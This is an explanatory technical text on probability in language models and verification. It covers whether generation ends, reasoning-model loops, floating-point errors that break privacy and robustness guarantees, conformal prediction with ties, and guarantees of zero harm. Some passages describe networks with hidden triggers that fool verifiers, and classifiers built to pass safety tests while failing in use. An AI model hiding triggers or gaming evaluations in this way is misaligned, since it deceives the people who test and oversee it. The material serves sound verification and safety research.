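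Now suppose that pₜ = 1/(t + 1)², so the chance of ending is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, and so on. Each factor in the product is t(t + 2)/(t + 1)². Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

½ × (n + 2)/(n + 1).

This tends to 1/2. The text never ends with probability 1/2, even though it could have ended at any step.

A model whose chance of ending shrinks more slowly can be tight. If pₜ = 1/(t + 1), the product is 1/(n + 1), which tends to zero, so the model is tight. But the average length of its texts is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite.

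Du and colleagues show that a model is tight if and only if some pₜ equals 1 or the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite. For example, a model whose pₜ values are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … is tight, but one with 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … is not, because that sum is finite. Each pₜ is an average over all the texts that could reach step t, and there are usually too many to compute it. It is easier to find a lower bound on the stopping probability at each step that holds for every text, then check that the sum of these bounds is infinite.

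### The Borel–Cantelli lemmas

The criterion follows from two standard results about an infinite list of events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.

If P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … is finite, then almost surely only finitely many of the events A₁, A₂, … occur (the first Borel–Cantelli lemma). The events don't need to be independent, because the sum equals the average number of events that occur even when they depend on each other, and a count with a finite average is almost surely finite.

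By the second lemma, if the sum is infinite and the events are independent, then almost surely infinitely many of them occur. This can fail without independence. If a single fair coin is tossed and every Aₙ is the event that it lands heads, the sum ½ + ½ + … is infinite, but with probability ½ none of the events occurs.

The steps of a generated text are not independent, since each token affects the next. Du and colleagues therefore imagine a separate, independent coin for each step, which lands heads with probability pₜ. The chance that the first n coins all land tails is the same product as before. If the sum of the pₜ is infinite, the second lemma gives infinitely many heads, so the chance that no coin lands heads is zero. If the sum is finite, the first lemma implies that only finitely many coins land heads, so there must be some coin after which all the rest land tails with positive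 probability. Unless some pₜ is 1, the finitely many earlier coins can all land tails too, so the text has a positive probability of never ending.

### Why transformers are tight in theory

Du and colleagues proved that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. An attention head takes weighted averages of vectors, and an average can't be longer than the longest vector in it. Attention alone therefore can't make the vectors grow, however long the text becomes. The remaining operations are continuous and act on one position at a time, so they also keep the vectors within a bounded region. After the last layer, the same bounded region contains the vectors for texts of every length. The end token's probability is positive and varies continuously throughout that region, so it has a constant lower bound ε > 0.

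The proof requires continuous activation functions and bounded vectors for tokens and positions. It also requires every token to have a positive probability, which excludes alternatives to softmax that set some probabilities to exactly zero. *Recurrent networks*, an older design that updates one state token by token, can fail to be tight because the state may keep growing. In one example from the paper, the end token has probability 1/(eᵗ + 1) at step t, counting from 0, and the text runs forever with probability 0.30.

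The theorem gives no useful value for ε. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and logits between −20 and 20. In the worst case, the end token has probability e^(−40)/100,000, or about 4 × 10⁻²³. If the probability stayed that low, the model would write for an average of seven trillion years at 100 tokens per second. With the float32 sampler described earlier, it would never stop, because that sampler can't select a token 40 nats below the top one.

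### When the sampler drops the end token

Truncated sampling gives unlikely tokens a probability of exactly zero, so the theorem no longer applies. Suppose that at every step 20 tokens have probability 0.0495 each and the end token has the remaining 0.01. Sampling from the full distribution produces texts of 100 tokens on average, but top-k sampling with k = 20 never ends because it excludes the end token. Greedy decoding also never ends with the tight version of the model that writes a's and b's, since another "a" is always the most likely choice.

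Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that a model that stops with probability one can run forever under any decoding method that always leaves out at least the least likely token. They constructed a recurrent network that stops with probability one when sampling from all tokens but always ranks the end token last, so these methods never select it.

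One experiment tested whether trained models behave this way by giving recurrent networks the first ten tokens of Wikipedia sentences and counting the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence. With greedy decoding, 12.35 per cent of continuations from a simple network reached that length, as did 1.53 per cent from an LSTM, a more elaborate type. With top-p sampling at 0.2, the figures were 0.06 and 0.13 per cent, and with sampling from the full distribution they were zero. GPT-2, an early transformer, reached a limit of 500 tokens in 37.91 per cent of cases with greedy decoding. Some of those texts might have ended soon after the limit, and no finite test can show that a text is endless.

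One remedy from Welleck and colleagues is to always keep the end token among the candidates. Rescaling can only raise its probability, so any lower bound on that probability in the model also holds for the sampler. The text will almost surely end, though it may repeat itself first. Greedy decoding needs a stronger remedy, because it picks the end token only when that token ranks first. Welleck and colleagues changed the model so that the end token's probability can only rise as the text gets longer. GPT-2 then always finished within the limit, but its perplexity on real text (lower is better) rose from 20.92 to 27.25.

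### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write long workings before they answer and can get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from AIME, a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature zero, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76 per cent of responses and a related one with 32 billion in 37 per cent. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent, but the larger model whose outputs it was trained on looped in only 4 per cent. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures.

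One explanation for why models loop is that restating something is easier to learn than making progress. Suppose that at some point in the training texts, the writer takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it splits the 0.7 evenly and gives each step 0.14, but it still gives going back 0.3. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so it goes back every time.

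Applying the temperature formula to these numbers gives the chance of moving on at each visit:

| Temperature | Chance of moving on | Average number of visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.0024 | about 410 |
| 0 | 0 | never moves on |

At any positive temperature, the model almost surely moves on eventually, but it still hasn't learned which step is correct. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. In a version of this task, a small transformer sampling at temperature 1 wrote 2.7 times as much as a model that had learned the probabilities perfectly.

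They also found that a model becomes more confident in a repetition the longer it continues. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trap, in which the model repeats an idea before it starts repeating the exact words. Truncated sampling can make such a loop inescapable. With top-p at 0.95, a token whose probability exceeds 0.95 is the only candidate, so the repetition continues for as long as every token in the loop stays above that threshold.

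Recent measurements of how often models reach a token limit before finishing vary widely. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, ran seven open models with 7 to 32 billion weights on programming tasks, using greedy decoding and a limit of 32,000 tokens. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the outputs were still in the reasoning stage at the limit. Across all the models, 94 per cent of the outputs that were unfinished in this way contained a loop. In the Qwen3 family, larger models ran out of tokens less often.

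Greedy decoding probably accounts for much of this, and most developers recommend a higher temperature for such models. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) generated 45,000 answers to mathematics problems with three models, two of them reasoning models, at the developers' recommended settings. Only 31 answers reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, and 25 of those ended in exact repetition. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

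The most capable models seem to get stuck less often. In *GVS5H* (2026), neither GPT-5.6-Terra nor GPT-5.6-Luna reached a limit of 128,000 tokens in 500 single-call runs on programming problems. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports one missing final answer in 500 for each of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus on a set of difficult questions, after rerunning a few of the questions with a limit of about 64,000 tokens. In *ExpConCAD* (2026), where models designed three-dimensional objects, 8.5 to 10 per cent of samples from Qwen3.5-27B repeated themselves until the context window was full, but none from GPT-5 did.

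### What a length limit changes

A limit of L tokens makes it certain, rather than just almost sure, that every text stops by step L. It also leaves only finitely many possible outputs, so ordinary sums are enough again. The probability that the sampler gave to longer or endless texts goes to texts that the software cuts off.

Responses cut off at a token limit may contain no answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an 8,000-token limit before completing its answer in three of six trial calls, because its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit. In *Made in Hungary* (2026), Racka-4B, a small Hungarian model, did not finish its reasoning within the 8,192-token limit in 1,013 of 1,154 responses.

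A higher limit helps if the text is merely long, but a loop will use up the extra tokens too. For a medical model in *MamaReason* (2026), continuing from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens produced an answer in 31 of 133 unfinished cases. Continuing to 3,000 tokens produced an answer in only 8 of the remaining 102 cases. High limits can also add a lot of running time. In Chen's experiment, the last 11 of 15,000 requests to Llama-3.3-70B took 53.9 per cent of the running time.

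Researchers also have to decide how to score the texts they cut off. Chen counted them as wrong. *LatentMD* (2026), a study of formatting errors, left them out, which removed 12.0 per cent of Gemini Flash's responses. Results that exclude these texts describe only the ones that stopped on their own, which may come from easier prompts.

Software can also limit the reasoning separately and make the model start its answer while there are tokens left. Twist and colleagues found that this could improve accuracy and reduce the tokens used per correct answer for models that often ran out of tokens. Some of the lost answers may already be in the reasoning, since many of the programming runs that reached the limit in *GVS5H* had a complete solution earlier in the text.

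## Do guarantees proved for real numbers hold in floating point?

Guarantees proved for real numbers don't always hold in floating point. Proofs that a method hides each person's data, or that a classifier's answer can't change within some distance of a given image, usually assume exact arithmetic. In floating point, researchers have broken the privacy guarantees of widely available software and found images within the certified distance that change the classifier's answer. For normally trained classifiers, most of the known errors are too small to matter. The danger comes from people who choose the inputs or the weights, because they can search for exceptions that random inputs would almost never hit. Conformal prediction, a method for producing sets of likely answers, keeps its main guarantee even when ties are common.

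### Noise that protects privacy

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of patients with a certain disease without revealing who has it. It can add random noise to the number. *Differential privacy* measures how well this hides each person. A method M satisfies it at level ε if

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

for every set S of outputs and every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data. This means that no output can change the odds between the two datasets by more than a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The US Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft have all used differential privacy, according to *Are We There Yet?* (2021).

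The usual noise for a count comes from the Laplace distribution, which has density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|). One person can change the count by at most 1. With ε = 1, the density of an output y is proportional to e^(−|y − 10|) if the true count is 10 and to e^(−|y − 11|) if it is 11. Neither density is more than e times the other, and integrating over any set of outputs gives the guarantee. Both densities are positive everywhere, so no output can rule out either count.

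A computer can produce this noise by drawing a uniform number u, calculating −ln u and choosing a random sign. To see how this can fail, imagine a very crude generator for which u has just four equally likely values, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. To two decimals, the possible outputs are:

| True count | Possible outputs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.61, 9.31, 9.71, 10, 10.29, 10.69, 11.39 |
| 11 | 9.61, 10.31, 10.71, 11, 11.29, 11.69, 12.39 |

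The two lists have no output in common. In exact arithmetic, an output of 10.69 would slightly favour a count of 11, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. With the crude generator, that output has probability 1/8 for a count of 10 and zero for a count of 11, so the count must be 10, and no ε satisfies the inequality.

Real generators have far more values, but their outputs also have gaps, which fall in different places for different counts. Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found that all four publicly available general-purpose systems were vulnerable and that a few queries could break the guarantee. According to *Tiny bits matter*, a blog post by the privacy software company Tumult, an attacker might learn whether a particular person was in the data, or even what that person's data were.

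Rounding the outputs hides many of these gaps. If we round the outputs in the example to whole numbers, a count of 10 can give 9, 10 or 11, and a count of 11 can give 10, 11 or 12. But an output of 9 still rules out a count of 11, because the generator's noise has a largest value. If we also replace anything below 10 with 10 and anything above 11 with 11, the output is the true count with probability 3/4 and the other count with probability 1/4. The guarantee now holds for some finite ε, but not for ε = 1, because the ratio of the two probabilities is 3, slightly more than the limit of about 2.72. A repair therefore needs its own proof, and Mironov proposed a repair that he proved satisfies differential privacy under mild assumptions.

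Another solution is to use discrete noise from the start. For a count, the noise can be a whole number k, with probability

(1 − q)/(1 + q) × q^|k|, where q = e^(−ε).

For ε = 1, the output 11 has a probability of about 0.46 if the true count is 11 and 0.17 if it is 10. Every whole number is possible under both counts, and its two probabilities differ by a factor of exactly e. The proof adds up probabilities instead of integrating a density, so it applies directly to the numbers the software outputs.

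The software must still draw k with the right probabilities. If it calculated k from the logarithm of a single float32 number, the noise would again have a largest value. Voráček and Hein (2022) note in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that OpenDP, a framework for privacy software, includes methods that account for floating-point errors.

### Noise that certifies a classifier

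A change to an image that people can't see may be enough to change a classifier's answer. *Randomised smoothing* can rule this out within a certain distance. The software adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the classifier, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a guarantee for this method. If the classifier gives some answer with probability p above 1/2 on noisy versions of an image, then the smoothed answer is the same for every image within a distance of

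r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified distance is about 1.16.

The proof works because a noisy version of one image could also be a noisy version of a nearby image, so no classifier can treat the two images very differently. In the worst case, the classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary. An image at distance d then still gets the same answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above 1/2 as long as d is less than r. The proof holds for any classifier, but it requires the noise to be exactly Gaussian.

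In floating point, the last digits of a noisy value can reveal its original value. Suppose a colour value is either 0 or 210/255, about 0.82, and adding noise gives a sum near 0.01. Float32 numbers near 0.01 are 2⁻³⁰ apart, and noise added to 0 could in principle produce any of them. If the original value was 0.82, the noise must be about −0.81. Float32 numbers of these sizes are multiples of 2⁻²⁴, so their sum is too. Only one in 64 of the float32 numbers near 0.01 is a multiple of 2⁻²⁴, and any of the others rules out an original value of 0.82.

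Voráček and Hein designed a simple classifier that exploits such differences. With σ = 0.5, it returns 1 for practically every noisy version of 210/255 but for only 46 per cent of noisy versions of 0, so the smoothed answers differ. Using 100,000 noisy samples, the standard calculation certifies that the smoothed answer is the same for every input within 1.26 of 210/255, although 0 is only 0.82 away. With the more precise estimate of p that researchers normally use, the certified distance is 1.9.

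The effect is much stronger for whole images, because a classifier can combine the evidence from thousands of colour values. With σ = 1, Voráček and Hein could change almost any colour value by at most 2/255 so that more than 1 per cent of the original value's noisy versions could no longer occur. If we do this to half of the 3,072 values in a small photograph, the probability that a noisy version of the original could also come from the changed image is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 in 10 million. The two images are at most 0.31 apart, so in exact arithmetic their noise distributions would share at least 88 per cent of their probability. We can therefore learn almost nothing about one image from samples around the other, unless we know more about the classifier.

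They also constructed a classifier that was certified to keep the same answer within a distance of 3 from each of 1,000 photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection. Yet each photograph had an altered version within a distance of 1 that changed the classifier's answer. A company could use such a classifier to pass a safety test if it knew the test images in advance.

The repair is to certify a classifier that first rounds the noisy image to whole-number colour values. The theorem still applies because it holds for any classifier. After rounding, each noisy value has finitely many possible results, and the probability of each is an area under the bell curve. The software calculates these areas to high precision and draws the whole numbers directly, using 64 random bits for each, so it never adds Gaussian noise in floating point. For 100,000 noisy copies of a typical photograph, the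 probability that any draw differs from the ideal one is below 4 in a million.

On the original counterexample, the repaired method correctly certifies a distance of only 0.6. On ordinary classifiers it makes almost no difference. In one setting, the share of 500 test photographs with a certified distance of at least 0.5 was 60.0 per cent with the repaired method and 60.2 per cent with the standard one, a difference of one photograph. The repaired method took 9.87 seconds per photograph, compared with 9.82 for the standard one, if the software reused the same noise for every photograph, and 31.7 seconds if it drew new noise each time. So there is no evidence that normally trained classifiers exploit the last digits, but the repair changes the results and, with reused noise, the running time so little that there isn't much reason to go without it.

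### Errors at the edge of the certified distance

Rounding can also make the certified distance itself too large. A linear classifier answers according to the sign of w·x + b, and the distance from an image x to the nearest change of answer is exactly

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

If the computer rounds R up, an image just inside the computed distance can lie beyond the true one.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested 10,000 random linear classifiers for each number of inputs up to 100. With many inputs, they found, for about half of the classifiers, a change to the input that was within the computed safe distance but altered the answer. This is plausible, since rounding should make the distance too large about half the time. However, they measured the size of these changes in floating point, which can make a change look smaller than it is. When they counted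 only changes for which an upper bound on the true size was within the distance, the rate fell to about 5 per cent. For linear classifiers trained on handwritten digits, the highest rate was 23.24 per cent with sizes measured in floating point and 0.16 per cent with the upper bound. For randomised smoothing, they report rates of up to 21.11 per cent, with sizes measured in floating point.

These figures make the problem look worse than it usually is. In one example the error was in the thirteenth decimal place, and an attacker who can change an image by a distance R can presumably change it by slightly more. But subtracting a small safety margin from every certified distance doesn't restore the guarantee. Jin and colleagues easily constructed a linear classifier whose computed distance was too large by more than 0.1.

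Their solution is *interval arithmetic*, which replaces every number with a lower and an upper limit. The software rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result lies between them. It then reports the lower limit of the distance. With this method, the attacks on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

### Verifiers for neural networks

A *complete verifier* takes an image and a limit on how much each colour value may change. It either proves that the network's answer stays the same within that limit or produces an altered image for which the answer changes. The *margin* is the score of the network's original answer minus the highest score of any other answer. The verifier looks for the smallest margin within the limit, and if it is positive, concludes that the answer stays the same.

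Some images will always have margins too small for a proof about real numbers to guarantee the network's answer on a computer. If an image that passes verification is gradually darkened until it fails, its smallest margin in exact arithmetic changes continuously from positive to negative. At some point, that margin is positive but smaller than the network's rounding errors. The verifier's result can then be correct for real numbers even though the network's answer changes on the computer.

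Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this idea to test a verifier called MIPVerify. They took 32 images of digits and 32 small photographs, darkened each so that it only just passed, and tried five ways of doing the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found that an alteration within the limit changed the network's answer. One fast but less accurate method accounted for 32 of the 82. They chose borderline images, so the experiment doesn't show how often the verifier is wrong about ordinary ones.

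Jin and colleagues tested images without darkening them. For each image, they looked for a small change that altered the network's answer, then used a verifier to check whether any change of that size could do so. For a normally trained network, the verifier's result was wrongly "no" for 1,531 of 9,671 images, or 15.8 per cent. Here too, the changes were at the very edge of the range that the verifier had certified as safe.

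More conservative verifiers have some protection against rounding errors. CROWN uses approximations that overstate how much the scores can change, so it sometimes fails to approve a network that is in fact robust. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, it approved 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still make it approve a network that wasn't robust, but only by designing the network themselves.

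This is a realistic concern for anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed networks whose actual robustness differed from what a verifier computed. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that these networks contained a hidden trigger. In later work, the trigger was a feature of the computer running the network, such as the order in which it added numbers. Such a network could behave well on the machine where someone tests it and badly on the one where they use it.

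### A check that allows for rounding

Murray studied a simpler check than MIPVerify's. Suppose the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance. If the margin at an image x is m(x), the answer can't change within a distance r as long as

m(x) > L × r.

In practice, L greatly overestimates how fast the margin changes, but this overestimate does not always cover rounding errors. Murray tested a program that performs the check in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, though the proof assumes that the network computes exactly too. With networks running in float32, Murray found counterexamples at distances from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. In float16 the distances went up to about 0.009, while in float64 they were below 10⁻¹⁴.

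Nobody would normally ask for a certificate at such tiny distances. At the usual distances, between 0.141 and 0.3, Murray found no counterexamples among certified test images for the original networks. But the program doesn't check how large the rounding errors are. When Murray altered the weights to make these errors about a million times larger, while barely changing the networks' results in exact arithmetic, the program still issued certificates. On handwritten digits, the altered network was right 98.33 per cent of the time, compared with 98.40 per cent for the original. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and 24 of these certificates were false. On images of clothing and on CIFAR-10, the search found 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those issued. The search wasn't exhaustive, so there may be more.

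A larger L would not solve the problem. However large L is, L × r shrinks to zero as r does, while rounding can change a score by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. Murray therefore adds a separate allowance E for rounding, which must cover every input within the distance r:

m(x) > L × r + E.

This condition is harder to meet, so fewer images pass. Running the network in float64 before releasing it shows the rounding errors more accurately, which allows a smaller E. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network, running in float32, classified correctly and the check certified.

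| Images | No allowance for rounding | With allowance | With allowance and float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (letters and digits) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (letters and digits) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. Allowing for rounding ruled out no images for networks running in float64, but for float16 the allowance was so large that no image passed. The results also depend heavily on how a tool accounts for rounding. On four of these five collections, an older tool that allows for float32 rounding kept only 1.3 to 70 per cent of the results it could verify in exact arithmetic.

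The method covers standard floating-point arithmetic but not hardware that combines several operations before rounding. Murray machine-checked the theory but not the separate program that produced these results. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. Other tools translate a network into ordinary program code and verify that code, but Murray reports that they solve few problems even in a benchmark whose largest network has 170,000 weights.

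### Removing the rounding errors

A network can also be designed so that its results don't depend on rounding errors. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the numbers inside the network to multiples of s₀ and the weights to multiples of s₁. In exact arithmetic, every sum of their products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the computer's error in a sum is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple gives the exact result, whatever the order of addition, so the verifier and the network compute the same numbers.

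Verifying quantised networks need not be fundamentally harder than verifying networks of real numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) proves that for the most common kind of property, the problem stays in NP, which means that if the property fails, there is a counterexample that is quick to check. Finding the counterexample, or proving that there is none, can still take far too long for a large network.

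In their work on provably robust networks, Hwang and colleagues proved that floating point doesn't limit how robust a network can be. For any robust classifier on floating-point inputs, some floating-point network gives exactly the same answers, and interval arithmetic is enough to prove that network robust. Earlier theorems for real numbers showed only that a network can come arbitrarily close to the desired function.

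The result holds even for networks with no activation function. In exact arithmetic, such a network can only compute a linear function plus a constant, however many layers it has. But rounding is not linear, and with suitable weights the rounding errors let the network compute any function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs.

The theorem shows that such networks exist but not how to train one. Hwang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, the best networks without a robustness proof were over 99 per cent accurate, while the best provably robust ones were below 63 per cent. The theorem also fixes the order of every addition, so software that adds in a different order would be running a different network.

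### Prediction sets when scores tie

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of answers instead of a single one and guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with at least a chosen probability, called the *coverage*. It needs n questions with known answers and a score that is higher the worse an answer fits a question. We calculate the scores of the n correct answers. If we accept an error rate of a, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

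The guarantee requires the n + 1 questions to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new question's correct answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains it exactly when its rank is at most k, so

coverage = k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − a and 1 − a + 1/(n + 1).

For n = 99 and a = 0.1, the limits are 0.90 and 0.91. Here k is exactly 90, so the coverage is exactly 0.90. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the upper limit for scores that are almost surely distinct. It notes that this assumption is often reasonable for continuous data, such as when the score is the difference between a predicted and an actual number.

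Scores for language models can tie much more often. Some companies don't reveal their models' logits, so *API Is Enough* (2024) proposes asking the same question many times and using the frequency of each answer. With ten samples, a frequency has only 11 possible values. Let the score of an answer be the number of samples that give a different answer. Suppose that for 100 questions, 99 with known answers and one new, the correct answers have these scores:

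| Score of the correct answer | Number of questions | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1 to 60 |
| 1 | 25 | 61 to 85 |
| 2 | 10 | 86 to 95 |
| 3 or more | 5 | 96 to 100 |

Each of the 100 questions is equally likely to be the new one. Whichever it is, the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores is 2, so the set contains the correct answer for 95 of the 100 questions. The coverage is therefore 0.95, above the supposed maximum of 0.91.

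*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives an upper limit on coverage when scores are tied. The extra coverage is at most the number of tied scores beyond rank k, divided by n + 1. In the example, five of the ten tied scores lie beyond rank 90, so the limit is 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95.

*Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025) gives a short proof that the lower limit still holds when scores are tied. The proof assigns every score an independent uniform random number and uses these numbers to order tied scores. All ranks are then equally likely, so the new score has rank k or lower with probability k/(n + 1). Whenever this happens, at most k − 1 of the other scores are smaller, so the new score can't exceed the threshold and the set contains the correct answer. Ties can only add cases in which the set contains the correct answer.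 The random numbers are needed only for the proof, so the software doesn't have to draw them.

If the software draws random numbers to break ties, it can remove the extra coverage. It always includes answers that score below the threshold, but it includes an answer that ties with the threshold only if the random numbers put it at rank 90 or lower. In the example, this happens for half of the ten tied questions, so the coverage is 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.90. The random numbers can also tie, but for 100 numbers, each with 2²⁴ possible values, the chance that any two are equal is about 3 in 10,000.

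Whether to randomise depends on the purpose. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) breaks ties at random to compare methods fairly, because ties can raise a method's coverage and make its predictions seem needlessly wide. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) also uses a randomised cutoff. The drawback for someone who just wants an answer is that the same question can get a different set each time, and chance alone may remove a correct answer.

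*Conformal Cascade* (2026) applies the ordinary version of conformal prediction, without random tie-breaking, to a system of several language models. It reports that its sets sometimes miss the correct answer less often than permitted, and attributes this to ties. This is harmless as long as the sets stay small. Frequencies alone can't distinguish between answers with the same score, so *API Is Enough* breaks these ties by adding two finer measures of uncertainty instead of choosing at random.

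Non-exchangeable scores are a more serious problem than ties, because they can invalidate the lower limit. If users ask harder questions than those with known answers, the new score will probably rank high, and the set may contain the correct answer much less than 90 per cent of the time.

Frequency scores can also produce sets that meet the guarantee but are useless. Suppose that for 12 of the 100 questions, none of the ten samples gives the correct answer. The threshold is then 10, the highest possible score, so the set has to contain every possible answer, including those the model never gave. Tie-breaking with one random number per question is not much better, because it leaves out all the unseen answers about 78 per cent of the time and includes all of them otherwise. More samples can help, because an answer that doesn't appear in ten samples need not be rare. If the model gives an answer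 with probability 0.2, it will be absent from all ten samples about 11 per cent of the time.

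## What does a claim of zero probability of harm promise?

A claim that a model has zero probability of producing a harmful output could mean that the probability is exactly zero, that it is very small, or that no tester has ever seen such an output. Software can make the probability of an output exactly zero if it can reliably check for that output, as it can for text containing a particular token. No program recognises harm that reliably, so a guarantee of zero harm is usually a guarantee about a substitute for harm, such as a list of words or another model's score. Tests that find no harmful outputs support only an upper limit on the probability.

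### Forbidden tokens and forbidden meanings

A mask gives a listed token a probability of exactly zero, provided the sampler has none of the faults described earlier. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that single tokens are an unrealistic example of dangerous behaviour because developers could filter them out. The behaviour that worries people usually takes a long text or a series of actions.

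Harm depends on what a text means, and many texts can have the same meaning. A ten-word harmful instruction with three interchangeable choices for each word has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, even without changing the sentence structure or the language. Masking one of those words would leave most of the versions available and would remove the word from harmless texts such as safety warnings. In principle, the software could block every harmful text up to a given length, because there are only finitely many, but somebody would first have to decide which ones are harmful.

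Training changes the logits, and softmax turns any finite logits into positive probabilities. If training widens the gap between a refusal and a harmful reply by 20 nats, the odds of the harmful reply fall by a factor of about 485 million but remain above zero. Further reductions also get harder, because reinforcement learning barely affects answers the model almost never gives. Truncated sampling may turn some of these small probabilities into exact zeros, but it removes tokens for being unlikely, regardless of their meaning.

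In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found small positive probabilities of harmful replies by sampling many replies to the same request. For some requests, a model refused most of the time but still gave useful instructions for something dangerous in a small share of attempts.

### A budget for harm

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, try to guarantee safe responses without retraining the model. They treat writing as a *constrained Markov decision process*, a series of choices with a limit on an accumulated cost. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each choice is the next token. A *task cost* measures how unhelpful the finished response is, and a *safety cost* measures how harmful the text is as it grows. A response counts as safe if its total safety cost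 stays within a budget d.

Many methods limit only the average safety cost. Suppose the budget is 10, and nine responses in ten have a safety cost of 0 while the tenth has a safety cost of 100. The average is 10, so the method meets its limit even though one response in ten is far over it. Ji and colleagues instead require each response's total safety cost to stay within the budget almost surely.

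To do this, they add a number z to the state, which keeps track of the remaining budget. It starts at d, and after a token with safety cost c it becomes

(z − c)/γ,

where γ is a discount factor, 0.999 in the experiments. With γ = 1 and a budget of 10, costs of 4, 3 and 5 would take z from 10 to 6, then 3, then −2. As soon as z is no longer positive, the task cost becomes infinite.

The proof of safety is then short. If a policy for choosing tokens produced over-budget responses with any positive probability, its average cost would be infinite, so a policy with a finite average cost produces them with probability zero. The theorem assumes that the best policy has a finite average cost, which requires at least one response to the prompt that stays within the budget. The guarantee does not cover prompts with no such response.

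The paper explains "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", but the theorem gives a probability of exactly one. A length limit makes the number of possible responses finite, so "almost surely" here amounts to "certainly". The guarantee is weaker in practice because the software only approximates the ideal policy and the safety cost only approximates harm.

The software, InferenceGuard, replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. The best response is still safe if the penalty is larger than the task cost of some safe response, but the software doesn't find the best response. In the main experiments, it draws 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter and continues from those. One version also uses a *critic*, a smaller network that predicts from the model's internal state whether the response will end within the budget. If no continuation looks safe,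 the software draws a second batch, avoiding the tokens it has just tried, and then continues with that batch even if it contains no safe continuation.

For most prompts, 256 draws should be enough to find a safe continuation. If 90 per cent of continuations were unsafe and the draws were independent, all 256 would be unsafe about twice in a trillion attempts, but if 99 per cent were unsafe, this would happen about 8 per cent of the time. The search is therefore most likely to fail on the prompts most likely to lead to harm.

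Ji and colleagues tested the software on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and Beaver-7B-v3, which had:

| Model and method | Responses within budget | Average reward (helpfulness) | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca alone | 29.47% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca with InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 65 |
| Alpaca with InferenceGuard and critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver alone | 75.89% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
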